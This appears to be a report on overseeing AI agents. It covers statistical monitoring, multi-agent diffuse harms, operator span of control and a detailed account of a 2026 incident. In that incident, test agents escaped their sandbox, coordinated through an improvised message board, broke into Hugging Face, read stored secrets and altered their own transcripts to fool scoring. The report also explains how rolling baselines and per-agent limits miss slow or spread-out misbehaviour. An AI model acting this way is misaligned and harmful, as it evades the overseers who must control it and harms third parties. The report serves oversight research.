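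|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 3 SD | 740 | 161 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Fixed threshold, 2.3 SD | 93 | 28 | 10 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 SD | 340 | 27 | 8 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 SD | 930 | 38 | 10 | 2.6 |

A fixed threshold of 2.3 standard deviations detects a rise of one standard deviation as quickly as the stricter CUSUM does, but it raises ten times as many false alarms. The fixed thresholds detect large jumps slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test. Even with the stricter CUSUM, a company that tested 1,000 measures every day would get about one false alarm a day.

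The petrol figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Margins had a standard deviation of 3.2 cents across stations and months, the same as the estimated rise where both stations adopted. If a regulator took one reading a month and the rise came all at once, the CUSUM would need about ten months to detect it and the fixed threshold nearly four years. The true delays would probably differ, because margins in neighbouring months tend to be similar and the rise seems to have been gradual.

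A CUSUM depends heavily on its baseline. Many monitoring systems update their baseline from recent data, which is sensible when workloads change, but it can hide slow changes, much as people come to treat unusual weather as normal. Suppose that probing at the company in the example rises by just 0.02 runs a day, from 16 to about 23 over a year. With a fixed baseline, the test should raise an alarm within about five months. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous 30 days, it rises along with the readings. Each reading then exceeds it by only about 0.3 on average, well within the allowance of 2, however long the rise continues. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it also produces alarms whenever the company gives its agents a new kind of work, so somebody still has to read the transcripts to learn whether an alarm reflects new work or more probing.

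### Losing influence through many small delegations

The slowest change under discussion would affect whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures without any AI system trying to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. Each decision to use AI in this way may be sensible on its own, since an organisation that refuses could lose out to competitors. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws.

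The best objection is that delegating a task doesn't mean giving up control of it. Shareholders leave decisions to managers and often get more of what they want as a result. If AI agents do what their users ask, people can use the agents to find out whether an arrangement is harming them and to campaign against it. People can also take the work back. On this view, people would lose influence permanently only if agents disobeyed them or if they didn't mind losing it.

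Kulveit and colleagues answer that an obedient agent serves whoever runs it, who may not be the person losing influence. In a small example from the petrol market, Assad and colleagues cite one software provider's report that 80 to 90 percent of station owners leave the program's default operation alone. The owners had little reason to take pricing back, since their margins had gone up. Drivers, who had never delegated anything, paid for the change. The example is limited, because drivers still had a competition authority to protect them and could buy petrol elsewhere. The objection seems convincing where the people affected can reverse a delegation without too much difficulty or expense. It is much weaker where a reversal would put them out of business, or where nobody remembers how to do the work.

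Researchers could measure whether people can take work back. An organisation could run a task without its agents for a day and record how much still gets done. It could also track the share of decisions that take effect without a person's approval. A simple count would have the same flaw as OpenAI's overall rate of unauthorised messages, since the number of delegated decisions could stay flat while their importance grew. Weighting each decision by the money or the number of people involved would help. For a whole country, statisticians could track the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, though both also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

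A fall in how often people overrule their agents is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agents have improved or that people have stopped checking. To tell which, an organisation could have someone decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers. If this person keeps disagreeing with the agent at the same rate while staff overrule it less, the staff have probably stopped checking.

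## Activity spread across many agents and places

People who look at one agent at a time miss patterns that run across many agents, much as people who look at one moment at a time miss slow changes. This happens even if every log is complete and somebody reads all of them.

### Totals that nobody adds up

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and a monitor raises an alert when any of them sends more than ten requests an hour to the same server. If each agent sends three requests an hour to one server, the monitor raises no alert, and a reviewer who opens any agent's log finds three ordinary requests for that hour. But the server receives 3,000 requests an hour, which might be far more than its owner agreed to. Because the limit applies to each agent separately, the company's agents could send 10,000 requests an hour without triggering an alert, and more if the company added agents.

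Lowering the limit to two would raise 1,000 alerts an hour, one for each agent, and none of them would show the total. Adding up requests by destination works much better and is easy to program. But somebody has to choose what to add up, and the right choice depends on the problem. If the agents try the same stolen password on 1,000 different servers, a count by destination shows one login attempt per server, and only a count by password reveals the pattern.

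Who can count agents' activity depends on how it is spread across companies and services. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company operating an agent can generally see all of its outputs, while the provider of an outside service sees only the requests that reach that service. A company whose agents contact 1,000 servers could therefore count all of their requests, but none of the server owners could. If the agents of 1,000 companies contact one server, only its owner could find the total. When many companies' agents contact many servers, no one has all the numbers.

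Chan and colleagues call an impact diffuse if it is hard to observe in single cases and clearest in aggregate, and give hiring as an example. If an agent picks candidates from one of two equally qualified groups of equal size 55 percent of the time, a company that hires ten people would expect five or six of them to come from that group. A fair agent would often produce the same result. Across 500 such companies, the group would get about 2,750 of 5,000 jobs instead of 2,500. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 35, so anyone with the figures from all 500 companies could easily see the bias.

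Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. An agent that needs 3,000 requests could divide them among sub-agents that each stay under a request limit, without intending to avoid it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An operator can record this on its own platform, but to an outside service the sub-agents may look like unrelated visitors.

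### Reasoning scattered over many logs

Reconstructing why a group of agents did something is harder than adding up requests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how planning and decisions spread over many contexts (the text an agent works from when it chooses its next step) and handoffs (the points where one agent passes work to another). As a result, no single log contains all the reasoning behind the outcome.

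Their example is a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, leaving out the departure airport and class of travel because the contractor never mentioned them. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The chatbot's log contains an accurate summary of the request, and the booking agent's log contains a valid booking. A reviewer who didn't know who the traveller was could read both logs without understanding them, in the sense used earlier, and find nothing wrong.

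Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text at handoffs with forms with fixed fields. An empty field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking until somebody filled it in. They also suggest logging each message along with what each agent inferred from it, which would have recorded the mistaken assumption.

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a name that suggested it was an export of the list. Agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The group searched for the list for four days, although people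 repeatedly told them it did not exist. People noticed the mistake in this case, when they had only four agents to follow. But anyone reading only the messages would have missed the file, which was a large part of why the agents kept believing in the list.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to find the cause when a group of agents does harm. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They think better record-keeping would solve the first two problems. That seems optimistic about the second, since a longer record can make the decisive step harder to find. Five agents that can all contact each other form ten pairs to check, and 50 agents form 1,225. If one agent instead assigns all the work to the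 other 49, there are only 49 pairs to check, at least if the agents don't also share files.

Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating, for example by withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The figure doesn't show how often such systems fail. These systems were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found in conversations with industry that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Customer-facing systems usually had one agent active at a time, which passed the whole context to the next. The main exception was programming, where a coding agent often starts several others to work in parallel.

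### Agents of different organisations

A company that runs all the agents can collect all their logs, but when agents from different companies deal with each other, each company keeps its own records and usually can't see the other's. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, the buyer notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's records show a normal sale to an authorised agent, while the buyer's show the lower limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

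Investigators could find this error by comparing the two sets of records if both companies agree to share them and the entries use common identifiers. Even then, the companies may use a word such as "deadline" differently, with one meaning the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive. The records also may not show who has to pay. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

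A company can also fully understand its own agents and still miss the larger pattern they are part of. Reid and colleagues imagine a market where many customers have agents that look for the cheapest provider of, say, electricity or insurance. When one provider cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The provider responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next provider. Each customer sees a sensible decision to save money, but together the decisions make prices unstable.

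Detecting activity spread across many agents requires data from many participants, who may be competitors or have duties of confidentiality. They can combine some information without handing over everything. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Those banks had a shared interest in stopping fraud, but companies whose own agents are causing the problem would have less reason to take part. On the open internet there may be no agreement to share anything, and a company may not know whether it is dealing with a person or an agent.

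### Feeds that only one person sees

On social media, a ranking program selects posts for each user, based partly on what that user has watched or clicked before. Users see their own feeds but know almost nothing about anyone else's. If the program showed a misleading advertisement mainly to elderly people, most younger users wouldn't see it, and elderly users couldn't tell that it was aimed at them.

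Outsiders have two main methods of reconstructing the total. One is to create test accounts with invented ages, locations or interests, have a script watch and click, and record what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ only in their stated age, then repeated differences between their feeds are probably due to age. But scripts don't behave like people. A script that always plays the first recommended video may get a feed that few real users would see, and the platform may detect and delete the account.

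The other method is to ask users to donate their data, either by installing a browser extension that records what appears on their screens or by downloading their history from the platform and sharing it. This shows what real people saw, but volunteers may differ from other users, and they have to reveal a lot about themselves. Rare content is also hard to find. If a platform with 100 million users shows an advertisement to one in 10,000, then 10,000 people see it, but a random panel of 1,000 donors has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 donors.

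The platform could answer such questions from its own logs, which record this activity but are not open to the public. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks, but the researchers still have to know what to ask for.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Combining records helps people see a pattern, but someone may also have to direct the individual agents. Robotics researchers have been estimating how many machines one person can handle for over twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple formula in 2003:

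machines per person = (time a machine works unattended ÷ attention it needs each time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Suppose a robot works for 27 minutes on its own and then needs three minutes of attention. While it works alone, the operator can spend three minutes on each of nine other robots, so one operator can handle ten in total.

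This result assumes that the robots need help one at a time, but in practice several may need it at once. The next table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution) and robots stand idle while they wait for the operator.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Robots working unattended, on average | Average wait for attention |
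|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 1.6 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 16 minutes |

Increasing the number of robots from 10 to 15 gets little more work done and makes each robot wait much longer for help. For oversight, the wait matters more than the lost work, because a stuck robot does no harm while it waits, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working.

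The attention each robot needs also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper, divide it into four parts:

1. Checking all the robots and choosing the one that needs help next.
2. Remembering what that robot was doing and what problems it had.
3. Working out what it should do now.
4. Giving the command.

The first part takes longer when there are more robots to check, and the second takes longer when their situations differ more. If the added time raises the attention each robot needs from three minutes to five, the formula gives 6.4 robots instead of ten.

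Olsen and Wood also found that people leave robots alone for less time than the robots can work unaided. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and waiting for it to get stuck, but this gave estimates far above the neglect times in actual use. Operators often redirected a robot early because they could see it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks because they didn't trust it with longer ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues tested a model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. The two most common older models overestimated how many robots people managed.

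In Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier research that one operator can command eight to twelve. The number depends on the task, so it is largely a coincidence that both figures are close to the ten in the example. A driver can handle only one car because it can't be left alone for more than a moment, while a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup.

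A more serious limitation for overseeing AI agents is that the formula estimates how many machines a person can keep productive, not how many they can check for misbehaviour. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that a robot can seem to be doing well because it is getting closer to its target when it is actually entering a dead end. An agent that works for hours without asking for help has a long neglect time, whether or not it is following its instructions.

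### Experiments with swarms

Some operators have commanded far more than ten robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field exercises at US Army training sites, where a single commander directed a swarm of 100 flying and ground robots. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload partly from body sensors. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, though for only a few minutes at a time, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. The commander still completed the missions.

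This is compatible with the formula, because the commander didn't direct the robots one by one. They chose a "play", a prepared plan for many robots, and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does in American football. If a three-minute command directs ten robots at once, each robot needs 0.3 minutes of attention, and the formula gives 91 robots instead of ten. But the commander then follows the play rather than the individual robots. The exercises show that one trained person can complete missions this way, but not how many individual mistakes that person would notice.

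Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then tried to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Compared with clips that followed a swarm of the same size, accuracy was lower when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones and slightly higher when it had shrunk by that much. After small reductions, participants still rated their mental workload as high, as if they hadn't yet recovered from the larger swarm.

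A company that suddenly doubles the number of agents per supervisor might therefore see more mistakes at first than the higher number alone would cause. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small and the task artificial. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could easily report a missing drone. Displays that summarise a swarm, such as heatmaps, can also reduce the workload, but operators often still need to look at individual robots to find out what went wrong.

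Some robots are hard to see even one at a time. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan presented autonomous robots measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), smaller than a grain of salt. Each carries a computer, temperature sensors and solar cells, and swims by creating an electric field that moves charged particles in the surrounding liquid. Light supplies its power and instructions. The robots can detect temperature differences of about a third of a degree Celsius and report them by moving in a pattern that researchers decode through a microscope. A microscope shows only a small area, so watching a large group would take many microscopes or a different way of reporting. The robots are still laboratory devices with very simple programs.

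### The number of AI agents per person

Programmers who use AI agents mostly run far fewer than ten at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft's research division who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. They sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was working on what. By the formula, three agents per person would mean that each works unattended for only about twice as long as it needs attention.

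Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed help. In an experiment, 16 developers using the tool completed 63 percent more tasks in a given time and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either. Still, the result fits the difference between keeping agents busy and understanding what they do, since a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without showing whether its work is sound.

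Agent use is heavier at AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that nearly 28.6 percent of users within OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point in the period studied, while outside users rarely ran agents in parallel. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, described how one engineer supervised about 50 workflows (automated sequences of agent tasks) that ported it. If each workflow had needed three minutes of the engineer's attention at a time, it would have had to run unattended for almost two and a half hours in between. Porting suits this way of working because the new version should behave like the old one. Automated tests can therefore check much of the result, though they don't show what the agents did along the way.

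Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running simultaneously on one of its internal platforms. If each person supervised ten agents, 3,000 supervisors would be needed at any given time. If one agent in 1,000 were misbehaving, there would be 30 such agents, but about 99 percent of the supervisors would have none of them in their group. Even a supervisor who checked all ten agents perfectly would most likely find nothing wrong.

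## Incidents in 2026: what was recorded and when it was noticed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's systems recorded almost everything they did. Staff saw parts of the build-up three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in itself until 20 July, a week after it ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test without internet access, and without some of its usual safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents could still reach the shared software store that held their message board, because they needed it to install programs. They later used the store to get onto the internet.

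### What people at OpenAI saw

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed | Type of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for each other | Nothing for about two weeks | Recorded but not read |
| Around 26 May | Used the message board and reached the internet | A team saw both | Read but not understood |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software store | An alert led staff to the message board, but the run continued | Read but not understood |
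| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found that agents had controlled it for nine days | Understood too late |
| 8–13 July | Built a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | Recorded but not read |
| 16–17 July | (Hugging Face announced the break-in) | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Read but not understood |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | An alert, and a day later the link to Hugging Face | Understood too late |

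According to OpenAI, the first message came from an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach during a training run. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own.

OpenAI dates the team's sighting only to "around the same time" as events on 26 May and doesn't say whom the team told. The team evidently knew that the internet access was against the rules. But agents kept using the board for weeks, so nobody seems to have treated the sighting as a sign of a larger problem.

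A security tool raised the 27 June alert after detecting agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The responders described the activity correctly but misjudged how much it mattered, so "read but not understood" fits this case only loosely. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the evening before.

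Responders discovered those rights because the agents were so active that the store failed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, they found an account that the agents had created for themselves. OpenAI took the store offline, replaced it with a fresh copy and fixed the weakness that the agents had used. But the incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

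Early the next day, agents were on the internet again, and by that evening they had a new board. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 4.38 a.m. UTC on 11 July. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. A security alert came only at 12.03 p.m. UTC on 19 July, and it concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the tests at 5.37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

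On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. The company had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software store. Each company held part of the evidence, and they found the explanation when they compared records. Without the alert about the other activity, this might have taken even longer.

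### Reading the record afterwards

OpenAI then let outside researchers read much of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what this involved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first notes in May and the events of 19 July.

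Their two main sources were a copy of the new message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit. When reassembled, the entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

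Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, but don't give an average length. If we assume an average of two million, the whole set would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words. Reading it once at 238 words a minute would take about 137,000 hours, which is 68 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Finishing within six eight-hour days would take more than 2,800 readers. If the average was five million tokens, one person would need 171 years.

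AI models could read the same text much faster. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 2.6 billion tokens in six and a half minutes. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

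The messages made little sense on their own. The first one on the new board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", in which an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks. To understand a message, the investigators had to find the transcript of the agent that wrote it and read what that agent had been doing at the time, which took much longer than reading only the messages would have.

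It was also hard to establish the order of events. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that each step took equally long. To test this, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of about 139,000 predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

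The investigators also had difficulty knowing whether they had the right transcripts. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators drew random messages from the board, they usually could not find the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied transcripts from every agent that a simple search linked to the board. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

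The larger set changed some of the findings. For example, the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had altered their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception in the smaller set had missed this.

### Mistakes by the AI analysts

The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also couldn't reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the program that scored the test, so the investigators merged the two categories.

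Some errors were matters of judgement. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The analyst that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

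They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and about 5 percent of the agents they studied ran on it. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

The analysts' work was difficult to check because they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages takes 35 hours to read. The investigators hadn't read the record itself, and they didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

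Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Their central findings, such as the existence of the board and the attack on Hugging Face, also rest on messages and transcript passages that they read themselves. The counts of how many agents did something depend more on the analysts.

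### Missing and altered records

The transcripts also had gaps. Now and then, an agent's virtual computer reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of its transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of what agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts seem to break off early. Altogether, the investigators believe they had records of a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

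Agents had also altered some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, and expect the true share to be somewhat higher. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI plays down the problem, writing that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

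Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. If the record is the same, the investigators' account is more convincing because they counted specific cases. According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scoring program, and there was little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The alterations probably mattered little for the break-in itself, since Hugging Face and the message board provided separate evidence of it.

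A nearly complete record also left some events unexplained. Around 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. If they are right, something unrelated to oversight may have slowed the attack more that day than anything OpenAI did on purpose.

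### A failure of organisation or of perception

Journalists have drawn different lessons from these events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises that OpenAI had several warnings and failed to act on them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts more weight on monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test.

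Each account fits a different part of the timeline. Up to 7 July, people noticed what was happening. A team saw the board, a security tool raised an alert, and responders correctly described what the agents were doing. But this information didn't reach the people who needed it, or didn't lead them to stop anything. From 8 July until the alert of 19 July, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing, although its systems were recording it. This failure was also partly organisational, because OpenAI had chosen to focus its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding work.

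The on-call staff had reason to expect alerts about hacking, because ExploitGym is a test of hacking. A responder who has seen many harmless alerts may need stronger evidence before stopping a run, much as observers become more cautious about reporting signals when real ones are rare. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its staff were handling in June. The scale of the activity also made it hard to understand. To find out what the agents were using the board for, the responders would have had to interpret messages that later puzzled three specialists who had a thousand transcripts to work from.

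But they didn't need to understand the board to pause the run. In the crash of May 2010, a five-second pause in trading seems to have helped months before regulators could explain what had happened. By the evening of 27 June, OpenAI knew that agents were communicating in ways it hadn't intended and using the store to reach other parts of its network. That was probably enough to justify a pause, especially since delaying a test is much less disruptive than closing a market. So the organisational explanation seems stronger for the period before the break-in.

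Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, which came from new runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. The agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were using the earlier board, so the habit could have persisted after any single run ended. The decision to resume testing probably mattered more. If the leaders had known about the message board, they could have kept the tests on hold until someone worked out what it was for.

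OpenAI couldn't rely on the agents to report each other, either. AI analysts searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of warning a person, but none of them did so. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent did raise an alarm when it saw a private key in some logs, but it posted the warning on the message board.

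### OpenAI's new response targets

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training runs and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most serious alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

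The pause rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that nothing was wrong to let it continue, which they could hardly have done, since the agents were using the store to move through the network. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as one of the most serious, but the company is still developing its framework for matching responses to behaviour.

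Under the new targets, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the assessment, OpenAI would have paused the tests on 19 July by 1.03 p.m. UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets and more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. A large group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. In the first three hours of the new message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour.

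The targets also leave out the time between an act and the first alert, because they count only from when a monitor flags a concern. If a monitor misses something for a week and staff then respond within an hour, OpenAI has met both targets. A target for the earlier delay would be harder to check, because the company would have to search old records for acts that its monitors had missed. OpenAI did this after the break-in, so it could do so regularly on a sample of runs.

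OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe testing this. It did run a different system, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, on some transcripts from the incident, and reports that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That result is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI chose these transcripts knowing that they contained an attack. A fairer test would mix them with thousands of ordinary runs and report the false-positive rate.

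Even if the claim is correct, paging staff only helps if they act on it. Agents had regained internet access three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, so a page one day before the breach could have come two days after they regained access. That would have left enough time to stop the tests, provided that staff didn't reach the same conclusion as on 27 June.

### Incidents at other companies

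OpenAI's agents have broken into real systems during tests, and according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that theirs had too in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured tests dating back to April. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards.

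| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a message board | From 12 May | Around 26 May | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Unknown | 30 July |
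| Meta models break into real systems | Unknown | Unknown | Between mid-July and 26 August |

Because of the unknown dates, the companies can't be compared on how quickly they noticed. Three to four months passed between the earliest tests and Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's monitoring may have caught the break-ins quickly, in April, in which case the company took months to tell the public, or it may have missed them until late July, in which case the company told the public soon after noticing. Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, so it may have searched its old records once it knew what to look for, but the dates alone can't confirm this.

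A team at OpenAI saw the message board about two weeks after the first message, but the public learned of it some ten weeks later, when OpenAI staff described it at a security conference, as Forlini reports. Earlier disclosure could have helped Hugging Face, since agents had already used its users' exposed credentials in May, in an unrelated run. Hugging Face would at least have known whom to call when it found the address of OpenAI's software store in its records.

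## Recording what agents do

The investigators at OpenAI struggled with missing times, messages they couldn't easily trace to an agent, and altered transcripts. An operator can avoid much of this trouble by deciding beforehand what each record contains, how records refer to each other, and who can change them.

### One task as a trace

Suppose an agent running a vending machine has to reorder metal cubes and passes the purchase to a second agent. The table shows an invented, shortened trace of this task. Each row is a span, the usual term for one unit of work with a start and an end.

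| Span | Parent | Operation | Data touched | Start | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | Shop agent starts the task | Instruction to reorder | 10:00:00.0 | 41.2 s | No error |
| A2 | A1 | Model call | 2,100 tokens read, 180 written | 10:00:00.1 | 4.0 s | No error |
| A3 | A1 | Tool call: stock lookup | Stock database | 10:00:04.2 | 0.3 s | No error |
| A4 | A1 | Tool call: ask purchasing agent | Order for 20 cubes | 10:00:08.9 | 32.0 s | No error |
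| B1 | A4 | Purchasing agent starts | Order for 20 cubes | 10:00:09.0 | 31.8 s | No error |
| B2 | B1 | Model call | 900 tokens read, 60 written | 10:00:09.1 | 2.5 s | No error |
| B3 | B1 | Tool call: payment | Shop's account, $400 | 10:00:38.5 | 1.1 s | No error |
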